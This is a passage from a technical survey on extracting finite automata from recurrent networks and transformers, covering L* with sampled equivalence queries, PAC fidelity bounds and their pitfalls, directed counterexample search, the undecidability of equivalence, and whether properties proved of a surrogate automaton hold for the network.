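Each counterexample forces L* to add at least one state. If some DFA recognises the language, L* finds the smallest such DFA with at most as many equivalence queries as that DFA has states.

When the teacher is a neural network, the researcher can easily answer a membership query by running the network on the string. TREPAN's queries worked the same way. But Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) say in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* that answering equivalence queries is almost always infeasible for practical systems.

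### Replacing equivalence queries with samples

Angluin's solution was to replace each equivalence query with a random test. The teacher draws strings from a fixed distribution and compares the automaton's labels with the correct ones. Any disagreement serves as the counterexample, and if there is none, L* stops and returns the automaton. For the i-th test, the number of strings is

n_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

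rounded up, where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement rate and δ is the accepted risk for the whole search.

| Test number i | Strings for ε = δ = 0.05 | Strings for ε = δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 1,199 |
| 2 | 88 | 1,337 |
| 5 | 130 | 1,753 |
| 10 | 199 | 2,446 |

The term i ln 2 accounts for the repeated testing. Each test is another chance for a bad automaton to pass by luck, so the formula halves the permitted risk each time, from δ/2 to δ/4 to δ/8 and so on. These risks never add up to more than δ, however many tests L* needs. Since (1 − ε)^n is less than e^(−εn), a sample of n_i strings keeps the i-th risk below δ/2^i. Each test after the first requires (ln 2)/ε more strings than the one before, which is about 14 in the middle column and 139 in the last.

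Anyone using the formula should check what δ means. Chen and colleagues use δ for the confidence itself, so their version contains ln(1/(1 − δ)). Setting δ to 0.05 in their version would give only 15 strings for the first test, with 5% confidence.

The result is a PAC guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ, the returned automaton disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Fernando and colleagues contrast this with exact identification, which L* achieves when the teacher can answer true equivalence queries. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) replaces membership queries with questions about which of two sequences ranks higher. Its algorithm also finds the exact automaton with true equivalence queries and an approximate one with sampled queries.

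The guarantee comes entirely from the test, so it doesn't depend on how the researcher produced the automaton. An automaton built by clustering hidden vectors can get the same guarantee if it is tested on a fresh sample. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of test to automata that can store data values.

### What breaks the guarantee

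The simplest mistake is to test on the strings used for extraction. A surrogate that stores the network's label for each of 600 strings has 100% fidelity on those strings, whatever it does elsewhere. The automaton that L* proposes agrees with every entry in its table by construction, so those entries can't count as test results. However, a fresh random sample may include some extraction strings by chance. There is no need to remove them, because they are part of the distribution, and removing them would measure the disagreement rate on unseen strings instead.

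Another mistake is to test several automata on one sample and apply the single-automaton bound to the one with the highest agreement. A test for a disagreement rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence, can use 59 strings if the automaton must agree with the network on all of them. An automaton that disagrees with the network on exactly 5% of inputs has a 4.8% chance of passing. With 20 such automata, the chance that at least one passes is about 63% if their results are independent.

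The correction relies on the *union bound*: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. For m automata, the researcher uses δ/m in place of δ. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of m, so testing 20 automata takes 117 strings, compared with 59 for one. Wang and colleagues extracted 130 automata from each network, which would take 154 strings. Testing only the selected automaton on a fresh sample again takes 59.

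The same problem arises when a researcher tests an automaton, revises it after a failure, and repeats this until a version passes. If each of ten rounds has 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 50% confidence in the result, because the ten 5% risks can add up to 50%. The true confidence may be higher. It would be about 60% if all ten versions were just over the limit and the tests were independent, but the researcher doesn't know whether that is the case, and the union bound holds either way.

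If the researcher fixes the maximum number of rounds in advance, each round can have an equal share of the risk. Ten rounds at 0.5% each keep the total risk at 5%, and with ε = 0.05 each round takes about 106 strings, or 1,060 for all ten. Angluin's formula is for searches of unknown length. It requires up to 1,366 strings for ten rounds, but an eleventh round would not invalidate the result.

Retesting the same automaton on new samples until it passes is worse, because the automaton doesn't improve between tests. An automaton that disagrees on 5% of inputs has a more than 99% chance of passing the 59-string test at least once in 100 attempts.

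### Extraction from recurrent networks with a guarantee

*Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) applied this scheme to neural networks, with the network answering the membership queries and random tests replacing the equivalence queries. Mayr's thesis, which extends the work, describes it as the first to analyze fidelity in rule extraction mathematically. The method gives a lower bound on fidelity across a whole distribution, whereas earlier studies had reported how often the automaton and network agreed on a test set.

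L* may never finish on a recurrent network, because the network's language may be one that no DFA recognises. Mayr and Yovine therefore introduced *Bounded-L\**, which stops when the automaton has too many states or a query string becomes too long. If the last automaton passed its test, Angluin's guarantee applies unchanged. If the search stopped early, the last automaton had k disagreements on a sample of n strings. For that case, Mayr derives the bound

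p ≤ (ln C(n, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of n. One way to understand the formula is that if at most k strings disagree, some group of n − k strings must all agree. Each such group has a probability of (1 − p)^(n−k), and there are C(n, k) groups to add up.

That sum counts many samples more than once, so the bound is valid but loose. For 30 disagreements in 600 samples, it gives a disagreement rate of at most 21.0%, compared with 10.0% from Hoeffding's inequality and 6.7% from the exact interval. Mayr notes that the bound tends to zero as the sample grows while k stays fixed, but k normally grows with the sample. If disagreements make up 5% of the sample, the bound stays at about 21% whatever the sample size. An exact interval would be better for reporting the result of an early stop.

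This formula also treats the final test as if it were the only one. Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, used it even for automata that had passed. In one experiment, they asked for a disagreement rate of at most 0.5% and reported achieving about 0.28%, based on final samples that averaged 1,899 strings. Angluin's formula gives 1,892 strings for i = 6, so these automata had probably been through several tests, and the tighter figure leaves out the risk from the earlier ones. (The 2020 paper prints a different formula for the sample size, (i/ε) ln(2/δ), but its reported samples fit Angluin's. With the strictest ε and δ = 0.005, for example, the average was 203,007, exactly Angluin's value for i = 7.)

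Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) correct the omission in a later theorem, in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They replace ln(1/δ) with nε, which is at least ln(1/δ) + i ln 2 and so accounts for all the rounds. They then take the largest value the bound could have at any round. When k is zero, this gives exactly the ε the user asked for. The supported figure in the experiment above is therefore 0.5%.

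The 2021 paper also shows how early stopping weakens the guarantee in practice. Its examples include a network that had learned to recognise balanced strings with two kinds of bracket, a language that no DFA recognises, and another that had learned the valid action sequences of a cruise controller.

| Network | Disagreement rate requested | Average sample in the final test | Average bound achieved |
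|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 0.5% | 1,795 | 0.56% |
| Brackets | 0.05% | 18,222 | 4.4% |
| Brackets | 0.005% | 186,372 | 16.2% |
| Cruise controller | 1% | 808 | 7.3% |
| Cruise controller | 0.1% | 8,071 | 22.7% |

Requesting a stricter bound produced a weaker one, probably because larger samples reveal rarer disagreements, so fewer automata pass and more searches end at a size or time limit. The loose early-stop formula then applies, and it can give a bound far above the observed disagreement rate. For a single sample of 186,372 strings, it gives a bound of 16.2% when the automaton and the network disagree on only about 3.6% of them. On the cruise controller, requesting a bound of 0.01% produced no automaton within the 200-second time limit.

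Mayr's thesis compares the bounds with disagreement rates measured on further random strings. In one experiment, Bounded-L* produced close copies of an LSTM that mislabelled 43% of test strings. Mayr ran the algorithm 20 times with ε = δ = 0.05. Every run reached the limit on states, yet all the resulting automata disagreed with the LSTM on less than 5% of strings, and the measured rates were always below the calculated bounds.

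The 20 runs produced six different automata, with 11 to 13 states. A second LSTM, trained on other data from the same language, gave eleven different automata, with 4 to 27 states. Their disagreement rates were all above 5% but consistent with the bounds. Mayr attributes the variety partly to the random tests, since different samples provide different counterexamples, which lead L* to different automata, and calls it a key concern for future work.

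### What the test certifies

Passing the test guarantees an upper limit on the rate at which the automaton and the network disagree, under the distribution that supplied the strings. Textbooks call such guarantees "distribution-free" because the reasoning works for any distribution the researcher chooses, but each test result applies only to the distribution sampled. An automaton that passes on uniformly random strings has no guarantee on the strings that the network receives in use.

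The test also does not certify that the two languages are equal, or that the models agree on any particular string. On random strings of length 10, a surrogate that rejects everything disagrees with a perfect network for the first Tomita language only on the string of ten 1s. The surrogate has a 31% chance of passing a test of 1,199 strings. The certificate would then be correct, because the true disagreement rate of 0.1% is below the certified 0.5%, even though the surrogate is wrong on the string of ten 1s. Reliably catching such rare disagreements would take many more samples.

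The test uses only labels, so it can't show that the surrogate has the same internal workings as the network. L* builds its states from a table of answers to membership queries and looks for the smallest automaton that fits those answers. For van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, it would return the two-state automaton. The guarantee about that automaton's labels would be valid, but it would give no information about the extra states that the network keeps.

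## Which disagreements do sampled inputs miss?

Random sampling seldom finds a disagreement confined to rare strings, even if those strings matter most. One example is the language of balanced brackets, in which every opening bracket has a later closing bracket to match it and no closing bracket is left over, as in (()()). Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 brackets, only 16,796 are balanced. An automaton that rejects everything therefore agrees with a network that recognizes balanced strings perfectly on 98.4% of all strings of length 20, and on 99.4% at length 40.

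### Balanced test sets

One remedy is to make half of the test strings balanced. The table below compares four automata with a perfect network on strings of 20 brackets. All four automata reject every unbalanced string. *Nesting depth* is the largest number of brackets open at once.

| What the automaton accepts | Balanced strings accepted (of 16,796) | Agreement on uniformly random strings | Agreement when half the strings are balanced |
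|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 98.40% | 50.0% |
| Balanced strings up to depth 2 | 512 | 98.45% | 51.5% |
| Balanced strings up to depth 3 | 4,181 | 98.80% | 62.4% |
| Balanced strings up to depth 8 | 16,778 | 99.998% | 99.95% |

On uniformly random strings, the depth-3 automaton scores only 0.4 points higher than the one that rejects everything. On the half-balanced set, the gap is 12 points, and it's also clear that the depth-3 automaton still gets most balanced strings wrong.

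The score on a half-balanced test set depends on how the researcher makes the unbalanced strings. Suppose the researcher flips one bracket in a balanced string, which changes the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets from 0 to 2 or −2. The three-state automaton for Tomita's sixth language, with brackets in place of 0s and 1s, accepts a string if that difference is a multiple of 3. It accepts every balanced string and rejects every flipped one, scoring 100%. But it also accepts about a third of all strings, including )))(((, and agrees with the network on only 68.3% of uniformly random strings of length 20.

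### Searching with a second automaton

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav look for disagreements deliberately. They let L* propose automata and use the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples. Alongside L*'s current proposal they keep a second automaton, the *abstraction*, whose states are regions of the hidden space. If the proposal and the abstraction differ, at least one of them must differ from the network. The search goes as follows:

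1. Explore strings one symbol at a time, starting from the empty string, and follow each string through the network, the abstraction and L*'s automaton together.
2. If the network and L*'s automaton give a string different labels, return it to L* as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, pair the region that the network is in with the state that L*'s automaton is in. A conflict arises if an earlier string paired the same region with a different L* state.
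4. When there is a conflict, find a continuation that L*'s automaton accepts from one of the two states and rejects from the other. One always exists, because L* proposes minimal automata.
5. Add this continuation to both strings and run the network on the results. If the network contradicts L*'s automaton on either, return that string as a counterexample. If it doesn't, the region mixes hidden vectors that behave differently, so split the region and restart the exploration.
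6. If the exploration finishes without a conflict, accept L*'s automaton.

For example, suppose that L* has proposed an automaton that accepts balanced brackets only up to depth 1. After the string `(`, this automaton is in the state "one bracket open". After `(()`, it is in its dead state, because the string reached depth 2. Both strings leave one bracket open, and the network's hidden vectors for them fall in the same region, so there is a conflict. The continuation `)` separates the two L* states, since the automaton accepts `()` and rejects `(())`. The network accepts both, so `(())` is a counterexample, and L* has to learn another level of nesting. If the network had rejected `(())`, the automaton would have been right about that string, and the search would have split the region.

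Every split after the first adds one region, with a boundary that a support-vector machine (a standard classifier) draws between the conflicting vectors. The first split cuts the hidden space along up to ten dimensions at once, which can create 1,024 regions. Without it, the initial abstraction would be so coarse that the search might accept a tiny, wrong automaton. For the same reason, the researcher supplies one accepted and one rejected string, which the search checks against every proposed automaton.

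Weiss and colleagues compared this search with random sampling on two networks, a GRU and an LSTM, trained on balanced brackets with the letters a to z mixed in. Both networks correctly labelled all of the roughly 44,600 training strings, which had brackets nested up to 11 deep. For each equivalence query, the random sampler tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, shortest first. Both methods had 400 seconds per network.

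| Network | Agreement on training strings, random sampling | Agreement on training strings, refinement | Depth reached, random sampling | Depth reached, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 87.12% | 99.98% | 2 | 8 |
| LSTM | 94.19% | 99.98% | 3 | 8 |

The automaton that reached 94.19% agreement fails on every string nested more than three levels deep. Unbalanced strings made up 36% of one training set and 43% of the other, so even an automaton that accepts every string would have scored 64% on the first and 57% on the second.

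The sampler found few counterexamples because nested brackets rarely occur by chance in strings over 28 symbols. Of all ten-symbol strings, about one in 4,600 consists of (()) with six letters mixed in, and about one in 3.1 million consists of ((())) with four. On the GRU, the sampler found only two counterexamples, one almost immediately and the other after 33 seconds. The refinement search found ten, each in 11 seconds or less, and nearly all of them led L* to learn one more level of nesting.

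The ninth of these ten was an unbalanced string that the GRU accepts. The GRU classifies every training string correctly, so no score on those strings could have revealed this error.

### An email address without an @

The same paper's LSTM for email addresses made no errors on its 40,000 training strings or its 2,000 test strings. The refinement search soon found that the LSTM accepts "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which has an @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the valid address the researchers had supplied.

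A perfect score on 2,000 independent test strings limits the error rate to about 0.15% with 95% confidence, but only for strings like those tested. Half of the test strings were valid addresses from a generator, and the rest included valid addresses with a few characters added, removed, changed or moved. "25.net" may be very rare among such strings.

Weiss and colleagues cite a similar case from Gorman and Sproat, whose number-normalisation network made no errors on 2.2 million validation examples but occasional errors on 240,000 new ones. If both sets had come from the same distribution, and the validation set had not been used to choose the network, the expected number of errors on the new examples would have been less than one.

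A counterexample shows that the automaton and the network disagree, but it doesn't show which is wrong. The search found seven for the email network, and the network was wrong on three of them. The other four, such as "@@y.net", were errors by L*'s automaton, which accepted strings that the network correctly rejected.

Finding counterexamples was also much easier than finding a good surrogate. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state automaton that agreed with the email network on the training set only slightly more often than chance. The paper suggests that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small DFA.

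Even when the refinement search finishes, it does not guarantee that the automaton is equivalent to the network. The search stops when the proposal matches the abstraction, but both can be wrong in the same way. This can happen because the abstraction takes each region's label and transitions from a single hidden vector. In 36 of 54 further experiments on random regular languages, the search accepted an automaton for exactly the language the network was trained on. In one of the others, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

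### A learner that never asks about ill-formed strings

Uniform sampling almost never produces balanced strings. A learner can also have the opposite problem. Da Silva and Yovine (2026) found this in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* with a transformer that another researcher had trained to recognise balanced brackets.

No DFA can recognize balanced brackets of unlimited depth, so da Silva and Yovine extracted a *visibly pushdown grammar*, which suits nested structures. They started from an existing learner, VPL*, which represents strings as trees. Only a balanced string has a tree of the right shape. When VPL* needs a label for any other tree, it uses "reject" without running the network.

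The original VPL* searches a recurrent network's hidden states for counterexamples. Da Silva and Yovine replaced that search with Angluin's random test, applied to trees, so the learner needs only accept-or-reject answers and also works on transformers. They also added a detector that runs the network whenever the learner queries a tree whose string is ill-formed. The detector records the network's answer for that string, but the learner still receives "reject".

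This learner extracted the exact two-rule grammar of balanced brackets from the transformer. During extraction, the transformer accepted 33 of the 78 ill-formed strings that the detector tried.

Da Silva and Yovine then let the learner use the network's real answers on ill-formed strings. Each acceptance led to new queries, and the search grew to 12,001 probes. The transformer accepted 9,535 of them, 4,464 with too many closing brackets and 5,071 with too many opening ones. The automaton over trees grew from 2 states to 53.

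The random test could not have detected this problem in the original learner, because it compares the proposed automaton with the answers the learner receives, and those are always "reject" for ill-formed strings. The resulting PAC guarantee is valid, but it applies to a hypothetical network that rejects all ill-formed strings. Such strings make up 98.4% of all strings of length 20.

In the results table, the 100% agreement for the transformer is between the grammar from the restricted learner and the grammar from the wider search, measured only on well-formed strings. It does not measure either grammar's fidelity to the transformer. Both grammars leave out the ill-formed strings that the transformer accepts, so they can agree perfectly with each other and still be poor surrogates for it.

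The acceptance rates of 42% and 79% aren't error rates either, because the learner chose the probes in response to earlier answers. Different trees can also stand for the same string, so some strings may count several times. Da Silva and Yovine say that estimating the error rate would require a separate sample from a fixed distribution. But a single accepted ill-formed string proves that the transformer doesn't compute the extracted grammar.

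The control experiments support the detector. On 15 targets that were visibly pushdown languages, it tested 24,228 ill-formed strings, and the targets accepted none of them. On an artificial target that also accepts balanced strings with one extra closing bracket in front, every accepted string it recorded had too many closing brackets.

### Why no finite sample settles equivalence

Marzouk notes that an algorithm can compare two DFAs exactly in polynomial time. If two DFAs with m and n states accept different languages, they must disagree on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols, so testing every string up to that length also shows whether they are equivalent.

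If a network replaces one of the DFAs, n is unknown. If the network were guaranteed to behave like a DFA with at most 10 states, testing a five-state surrogate over two symbols would take 16,383 strings. With a limit of 50 states, it would take about 18 quadrillion. With no limit, the surrogate and the network could agree on any finite set of strings and still disagree on a longer one.

Inspecting the network's weights doesn't remove the difficulty in general. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) studied recurrent language models, which assign each string a value, usually its probability. Their main result covers networks with one hidden layer, rational weights, unlimited numerical precision and ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every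 such network and every deterministic probabilistic automaton, whether the two assign the same value to every string.

The proof uses the halting problem: no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it ever stops. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network that reads a string of a's and simulates one step of a program per symbol. Until the program stops, the network gives a string of n a's the weight 1/2^(n+1), as a certain one-state automaton does. When the program stops, the network's output changes, so the network and automaton are equivalent only if the program runs forever. Agreement on every string up to length 1,000 shows only that the program doesn't stop within 1,000 steps.

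It follows that no algorithm can compute an exact distance between such networks and automata, because a distance of zero means that they are equivalent. Two further results concern easier versions of the problem:

- *A limit on string length.* Deciding whether an automaton and a ReLU network agree on all strings up to length m is EXP-hard, which means that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Here size includes the number of binary digits in m, so a limit of a million adds only 20 digits.
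- *Weights that form a probability distribution.* In this case an algorithm can decide whether the two models' probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount c on any string, whatever computable activation function the network uses. It checks strings one by one until each model has assigned at least 1 − c of its total probability. No remaining string can then have a probability above c in either model, so the difference can't exceed c. With a limit on string length, however, the problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist.

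These theorems compare weights, whereas fidelity compares labels. A language model becomes a classifier if it accepts every string whose weight reaches a threshold. Marzouk and de la Higuera list as an open problem whether an algorithm can decide if such a classifier is equivalent to a given DFA. Another of their results seems to imply that no algorithm can do this for ReLU networks. They show that no algorithm can decide whether the classifier and a given DFA accept any string in common. Their proof uses a DFA that accepts every string, so the problem becomes whether the classifier accepts any string at all. An algorithm for equivalence could decide that by comparing the classifier with the DFA that rejects every string.

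Real networks have limited precision and therefore finitely many hidden states, so equivalence is decidable in principle. This helps little in practice, because a hidden state of 50 32-bit numbers has 2^1600 possible values. The NP-hardness result also holds at limited precision, and Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that it extends to LSTMs and GRUs.

All of these results are about the worst case, and a particular trained network may be much easier to check than the ones in the proofs. The results also do not rule out searching for disagreements between a classifier and an automaton, since trying all strings in order of length will eventually reveal one if any exist. But the searcher does not know when it is safe to stop, so much depends on how early a search reaches the disagreements.

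### Conformance testing

Software engineers use *conformance testing* to check whether a system behaves like a model of it, often with tests derived from the model. Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues applied this to extraction in *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*. L* constructs an automaton, whose structure determines which strings to try on the network. Unlike the refinement search, this requires no access to hidden states.

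Their main method, random-W, builds each test string from a path to some state of the proposed automaton, followed by a few random symbols and a continuation that helps distinguish the automaton's states. It can therefore start from any state, including those that ordinary random strings may seldom reach.

*Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) reports a comparison of three ways of finding counterexamples for L*: the refinement search, random sampling with a PAC guarantee, and conformance testing. The networks were trained on the Tomita languages, and all had 100% accuracy on their training and validation strings. The table gives the number of states in the final automaton. The second column comes from the languages' definitions.

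| Language | Correct DFA | Refinement search | Random sampling | Conformance testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

L* adds a state only when the network's answers require one, so an automaton larger than the correct DFA proves that the network hasn't learned the language exactly. By that standard, only the network for language 4 may have learned its language exactly. For language 3, the refinement search and random sampling both returned an automaton with the correct five states, and a researcher who used only these two methods could easily have concluded that the network was perfect.

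Muškardin treats the largest automaton as the most accurate because every counterexample adds states. More states mean the search has uncovered more of the network's behaviour, but they don't guarantee higher fidelity. The 134-state automaton for the email network was close to useless despite its size. Agreement rates on a common set of strings would have shown whether the largest automaton in the table was the most accurate.

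In a separate run on language 3, random sampling needed 33,929 strings to find a disagreement between the network and the correct five-state automaton, while conformance testing needed 1,428. Conformance testing then needed at most 124 strings to find each later counterexample, whereas random sampling needed at least 20,000 for each of its next two and then stopped at 46 states. Later tests can start from the states that earlier counterexamples added.

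Random sampling would probably have accepted the five-state automaton under a looser requirement. Angluin's formula requires only 6,685 strings in the third test to certify a disagreement rate of at most 0.1% with 99% confidence, and it took 33,929 to find a disagreement. The certified bound would probably have been correct, since one disagreement in 33,929 strings suggests a rate far below 0.1%.

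The balanced-bracket experiments show this more clearly. Random sampling with those settings found two counterexamples and then accepted an automaton. Random-W found further counterexamples after 166 test strings on average. Muškardin also designed a test for this kind of language that mostly picks symbols that change the automaton's state, so it uses few letters. That test needed about seven strings on average to find one.

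None of this contradicts the PAC guarantee, which covers only the distribution sampled. But Muškardin warns that the guarantee can create a false sense of security, and prefers conformance testing when the strings the network will process in use are unknown. That preference is reasonable for finding errors, but conformance testing gives no bound on how often they occur, and a search that finds none may have tested the wrong strings. A researcher can use directed tests to improve the automaton and then measure its disagreement rate on a fresh random sample.

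In this comparison, the refinement search also stopped after finding two counterexamples on the bracket network, and conformance testing then found more within seconds. The refinement search had found ten on a different network in earlier experiments by Weiss and colleagues, so how well a directed search performs evidently depends on the network as well as the method.

A search can also target one kind of error. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that looks for strings the network accepts in violation of a given specification. A loop in the extracted automaton often yields a family of such strings, which suggests a systematic fault rather than an isolated error.

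### Rare disagreements and readable automata

Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, describe their winning entry in a competition to extract simple models from trained networks. For one network, they extracted an 18-state automaton with an error rate of 0.0002% on the organisers' hidden test set. Stronger testing still found many strings on which the automaton and the network disagreed, and the automaton grew substantially. They suspect that the network was trained on a regular language but failed to generalise to all strings.

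For another network, an eight-state automaton scored 100% on the sampled inputs, but stronger testing produced a ten-state automaton. The network must therefore disagree with the eight-state automaton on some strings that were not in the sample.

Whether such disagreements are worth searching for depends on the use. Two errors per million hardly matter in a readable summary of typical behaviour, but they could matter a great deal to someone who needs to rule out a dangerous output. Correcting the automaton for each disagreement can also make it too large to read. For a third network, which may have learned a language that no DFA recognises, Muškardin and colleagues reduced the automaton's error rate from 0.12% to 0.075% by increasing its size from 200 states to 7,708. A person trying to understand that network would probably do better with a smaller automaton and a list of strings it is known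 to misclassify.

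## Does a property proved of the surrogate hold for the network?

Researchers often extract an automaton to prove something about the network. If a second automaton describes a set of forbidden strings, a model checker can determine whether the extracted automaton accepts any of them, however long they are. For a network that has learned the valid action sequences of a cruise controller, the forbidden set might contain every sequence in which the car brakes twice without accelerating in between. But a proof that the automaton accepts none of these sequences doesn't cover the network, which may still accept some of them.

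### The transfer bound

Suppose the network violates a property by accepting a forbidden string. If the surrogate gives that string the same label, it violates the property too. Otherwise, the string is a disagreement. So for strings drawn from any fixed distribution,

Pr(network violates) ≤ Pr(surrogate violates) + Pr(network and surrogate disagree)

Mayr and colleagues prove the most useful case, in which the surrogate never violates the property. The network can then violate it only on inputs where the two models disagree. If a random test has shown with 95% confidence that they disagree on at most 0.5% of inputs, the network violates the property on at most 0.5% of inputs, with the same confidence.

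The network's violation rate is at least the surrogate's violation rate minus the disagreement rate. If 3% of inputs are forbidden strings that the surrogate accepts, and the disagreement rate is at most 0.5%, then at least 2.5% of inputs are forbidden strings that the network accepts. If the surrogate's violation rate is only 0.3%, the network may have no violations.

Chen and colleagues apply the transfer bound to computer programs. If their automaton contains no path that leads to an error, they conclude that the program rarely takes such a path. In practice, they say, someone who runs the same testing tool on the program again with the same settings is unlikely to find an error.

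Testing the network against the property directly is simpler than using a surrogate, and on the same sample it never gives a worse bound. Suppose a surrogate satisfies the property and agrees with the network on all 600 sampled strings. Then the network can't have violated the property on any of them, so checking its answers directly would have given the same 0.5% bound on its violation rate. With six disagreements, the bound obtained through the surrogate rises to 2.0%, but the direct bound stays at 0.5% if none of the six is a violation.

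The surrogate is still useful if the researcher has many properties to check. A bound on the disagreement rate applies to every property that the surrogate satisfies, including those the researcher thinks of after the test. Chen and colleagues mention this reuse as an advantage of keeping the model.

### Rare but dangerous inputs

The transfer bound limits violations as a share of all inputs, but a safety engineer usually wants to know what share of the *dangerous* inputs the network mishandles. If dangerous inputs have probability q and the surrogate handles all of them correctly, that share is at most the disagreement rate divided by q. The table uses a disagreement rate of at most 0.5%.

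| Dangerous inputs as a share of all inputs | Share of dangerous inputs the network could mishandle |
|---|---|
| 10% | up to 5% |
| 1% | up to 50% |
| 0.5% | all |
| 0.1% | all |

In the last row, 1 in 1,000 inputs is dangerous. The network could mishandle all of them and still disagree with the surrogate only a fifth as often as the bound allows.

To show that the network mishandles at most 1% of these inputs, the researcher would need to show a disagreement rate of at most 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 random strings without a disagreement. If the researcher can generate dangerous inputs directly, 299 without a disagreement are enough, but finding a realistic generator may be difficult. Chen and colleagues give an extreme example, a branch that a program takes only when two 64-bit integers are both zero. Random inputs reach it with probability 2^−128.

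### Checking stability exactly

The transfer bound applies to properties that a single input can violate. Stability instead depends on all the inputs near a given one. A model is stable at an input if no small change to it flips the model's label. Hong and colleagues check this property exactly on register automata, which store numbers and compare later inputs with them. With one register, an automaton can recognise strictly increasing sequences by storing each number and requiring the next to be larger.

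Lowering the last number in the sequence 1, 3, 3.5 by 0.5 produces a tie and flips this automaton's label. In 1, 3, 5, the last number has to fall by 2 to flip the label. If only the last number can change, and by less than 1, the automaton is unstable at the first sequence and stable at the second.

An input has infinitely many neighbours, but Hong and colleagues prove that a checker needs to consider only finitely many values, such as the numbers in the original sequence and the constants in the automaton. The checker builds a graph and weights each edge by the size of the change it represents. The shortest path to a flipped label then gives the smallest change that flips the label. The search also covers sequences of other lengths when the distance measure allows them.

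The full procedure uses the network only to label sequences:

1. Learn a small register automaton from 738 labelled sequences.
2. Compare it with the network on 600 fresh sequences, allowing at most 30 disagreements.
3. On each sequence where they agree, search for a nearby sequence that flips the automaton's label.
4. Run the network on any such sequence. If the network's label flips too, stop and report the sequence as a *witness* that the network is unstable.
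5. If only the automaton's label flips, add the sequence to the training data. Add any disagreements from the second step as well, and learn a new automaton.
6. Accept the automaton if it passes the agreement test and the search finds no flips. Give up after ten rounds.

Hong and colleagues ran this on 19 tasks: variants of the seven Tomita languages, eleven patterns of rising and falling numbers, and telling handwritten 1s from other digits. For each task, they ran an LSTM and a transformer with each of five distance measures, for a total of 190 runs.

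| Permitted change | Surrogate accepted | Network's label flipped too | Inconclusive | Flips of the automaton only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last number, by less than 1 | 21 | 14 | 3 | 358 |
| Any numbers, by less than 1 in total | 15 | 19 | 4 | 835 |
| One substitution | 2 | 35 | 1 | 50 |
| One substitution, insertion or deletion | 0 | 36 | 2 | 362 |
| Time warping, at a cost below 1 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 232 |
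| Total | 38 | 142 | 10 | 1,837 |

The last column covers only the runs that reached a conclusion. Time warping lets a sequence repeat a value without increasing the measured distance. In 26 of the 38 runs with this measure, such repetition alone changed the network's label.

The 142 witnesses are not necessarily errors by the networks. Repeating a number in a strictly increasing sequence makes it no longer strictly increasing, so a correct network should change its answer. Likewise, substituting one symbol for another changes whether the count of each is even. A witness shows that a small change to the input alters the label, but someone still has to decide whether it should.

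The accepted surrogates agreed with their networks on at least 95.2% of the validation sequences, with a median of 99.6%. Yet in the runs that reached a conclusion, the search found 1,837 changes that flipped the automaton's label but not the network's. Searching for changes that flip the automaton's label is evidently a good way to find disagreements, even when random samples show few.

### What acceptance guarantees

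For an accepted automaton, Hong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that it agrees with the network on a random input and is stable there. With their settings, and a 5% risk for each part of the claim, the bound is 89.5% with 90% confidence. They stress that the guarantee applies to the automaton. The network may still change its output on a nearby input where the automaton does not, and the procedure doesn't search for such cases.

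A property proved of the surrogate can fail for the network even when the two rarely disagree. Suppose that an automaton accepts every string of seven binary symbols, so that no substitution changes its answer. A Hamming code is a set of 16 of these 128 strings such that every other string is one substitution away from one of them. If the network rejects only those 16, it disagrees with the automaton on 12.5% of strings, but each of the 128 strings has a single substitution that changes the network's answer. With strings of 255 symbols, the same construction needs a disagreement rate of only 1 in 256, or about 0.4%.

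The guarantee also covers only one round, but the procedure can run more than one. Hong and colleagues give the usual correction for repeated testing, and without it the theorem guarantees nothing after ten rounds. The correction would raise the sample from 600 to 1,060 sequences per round. The experiments used 600 with a limit of ten rounds, so they evidently did not include the correction.

The omission does little harm here because Hoeffding's inequality, which determined the sample size, is very conservative. An automaton that disagrees with its network on 10% of inputs has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing 30 or fewer disagreements in 600 samples. Even over ten rounds, the chance of accepting such an automaton is below 1 in 10,000. The stability part of the bound does need correcting, but only from 0.5% to 0.9%, which makes the combined figure 89.1% with about 95% confidence.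 Also, only 36 of the 180 runs that reached a conclusion needed more than one round.

### Confirming each violation on the network

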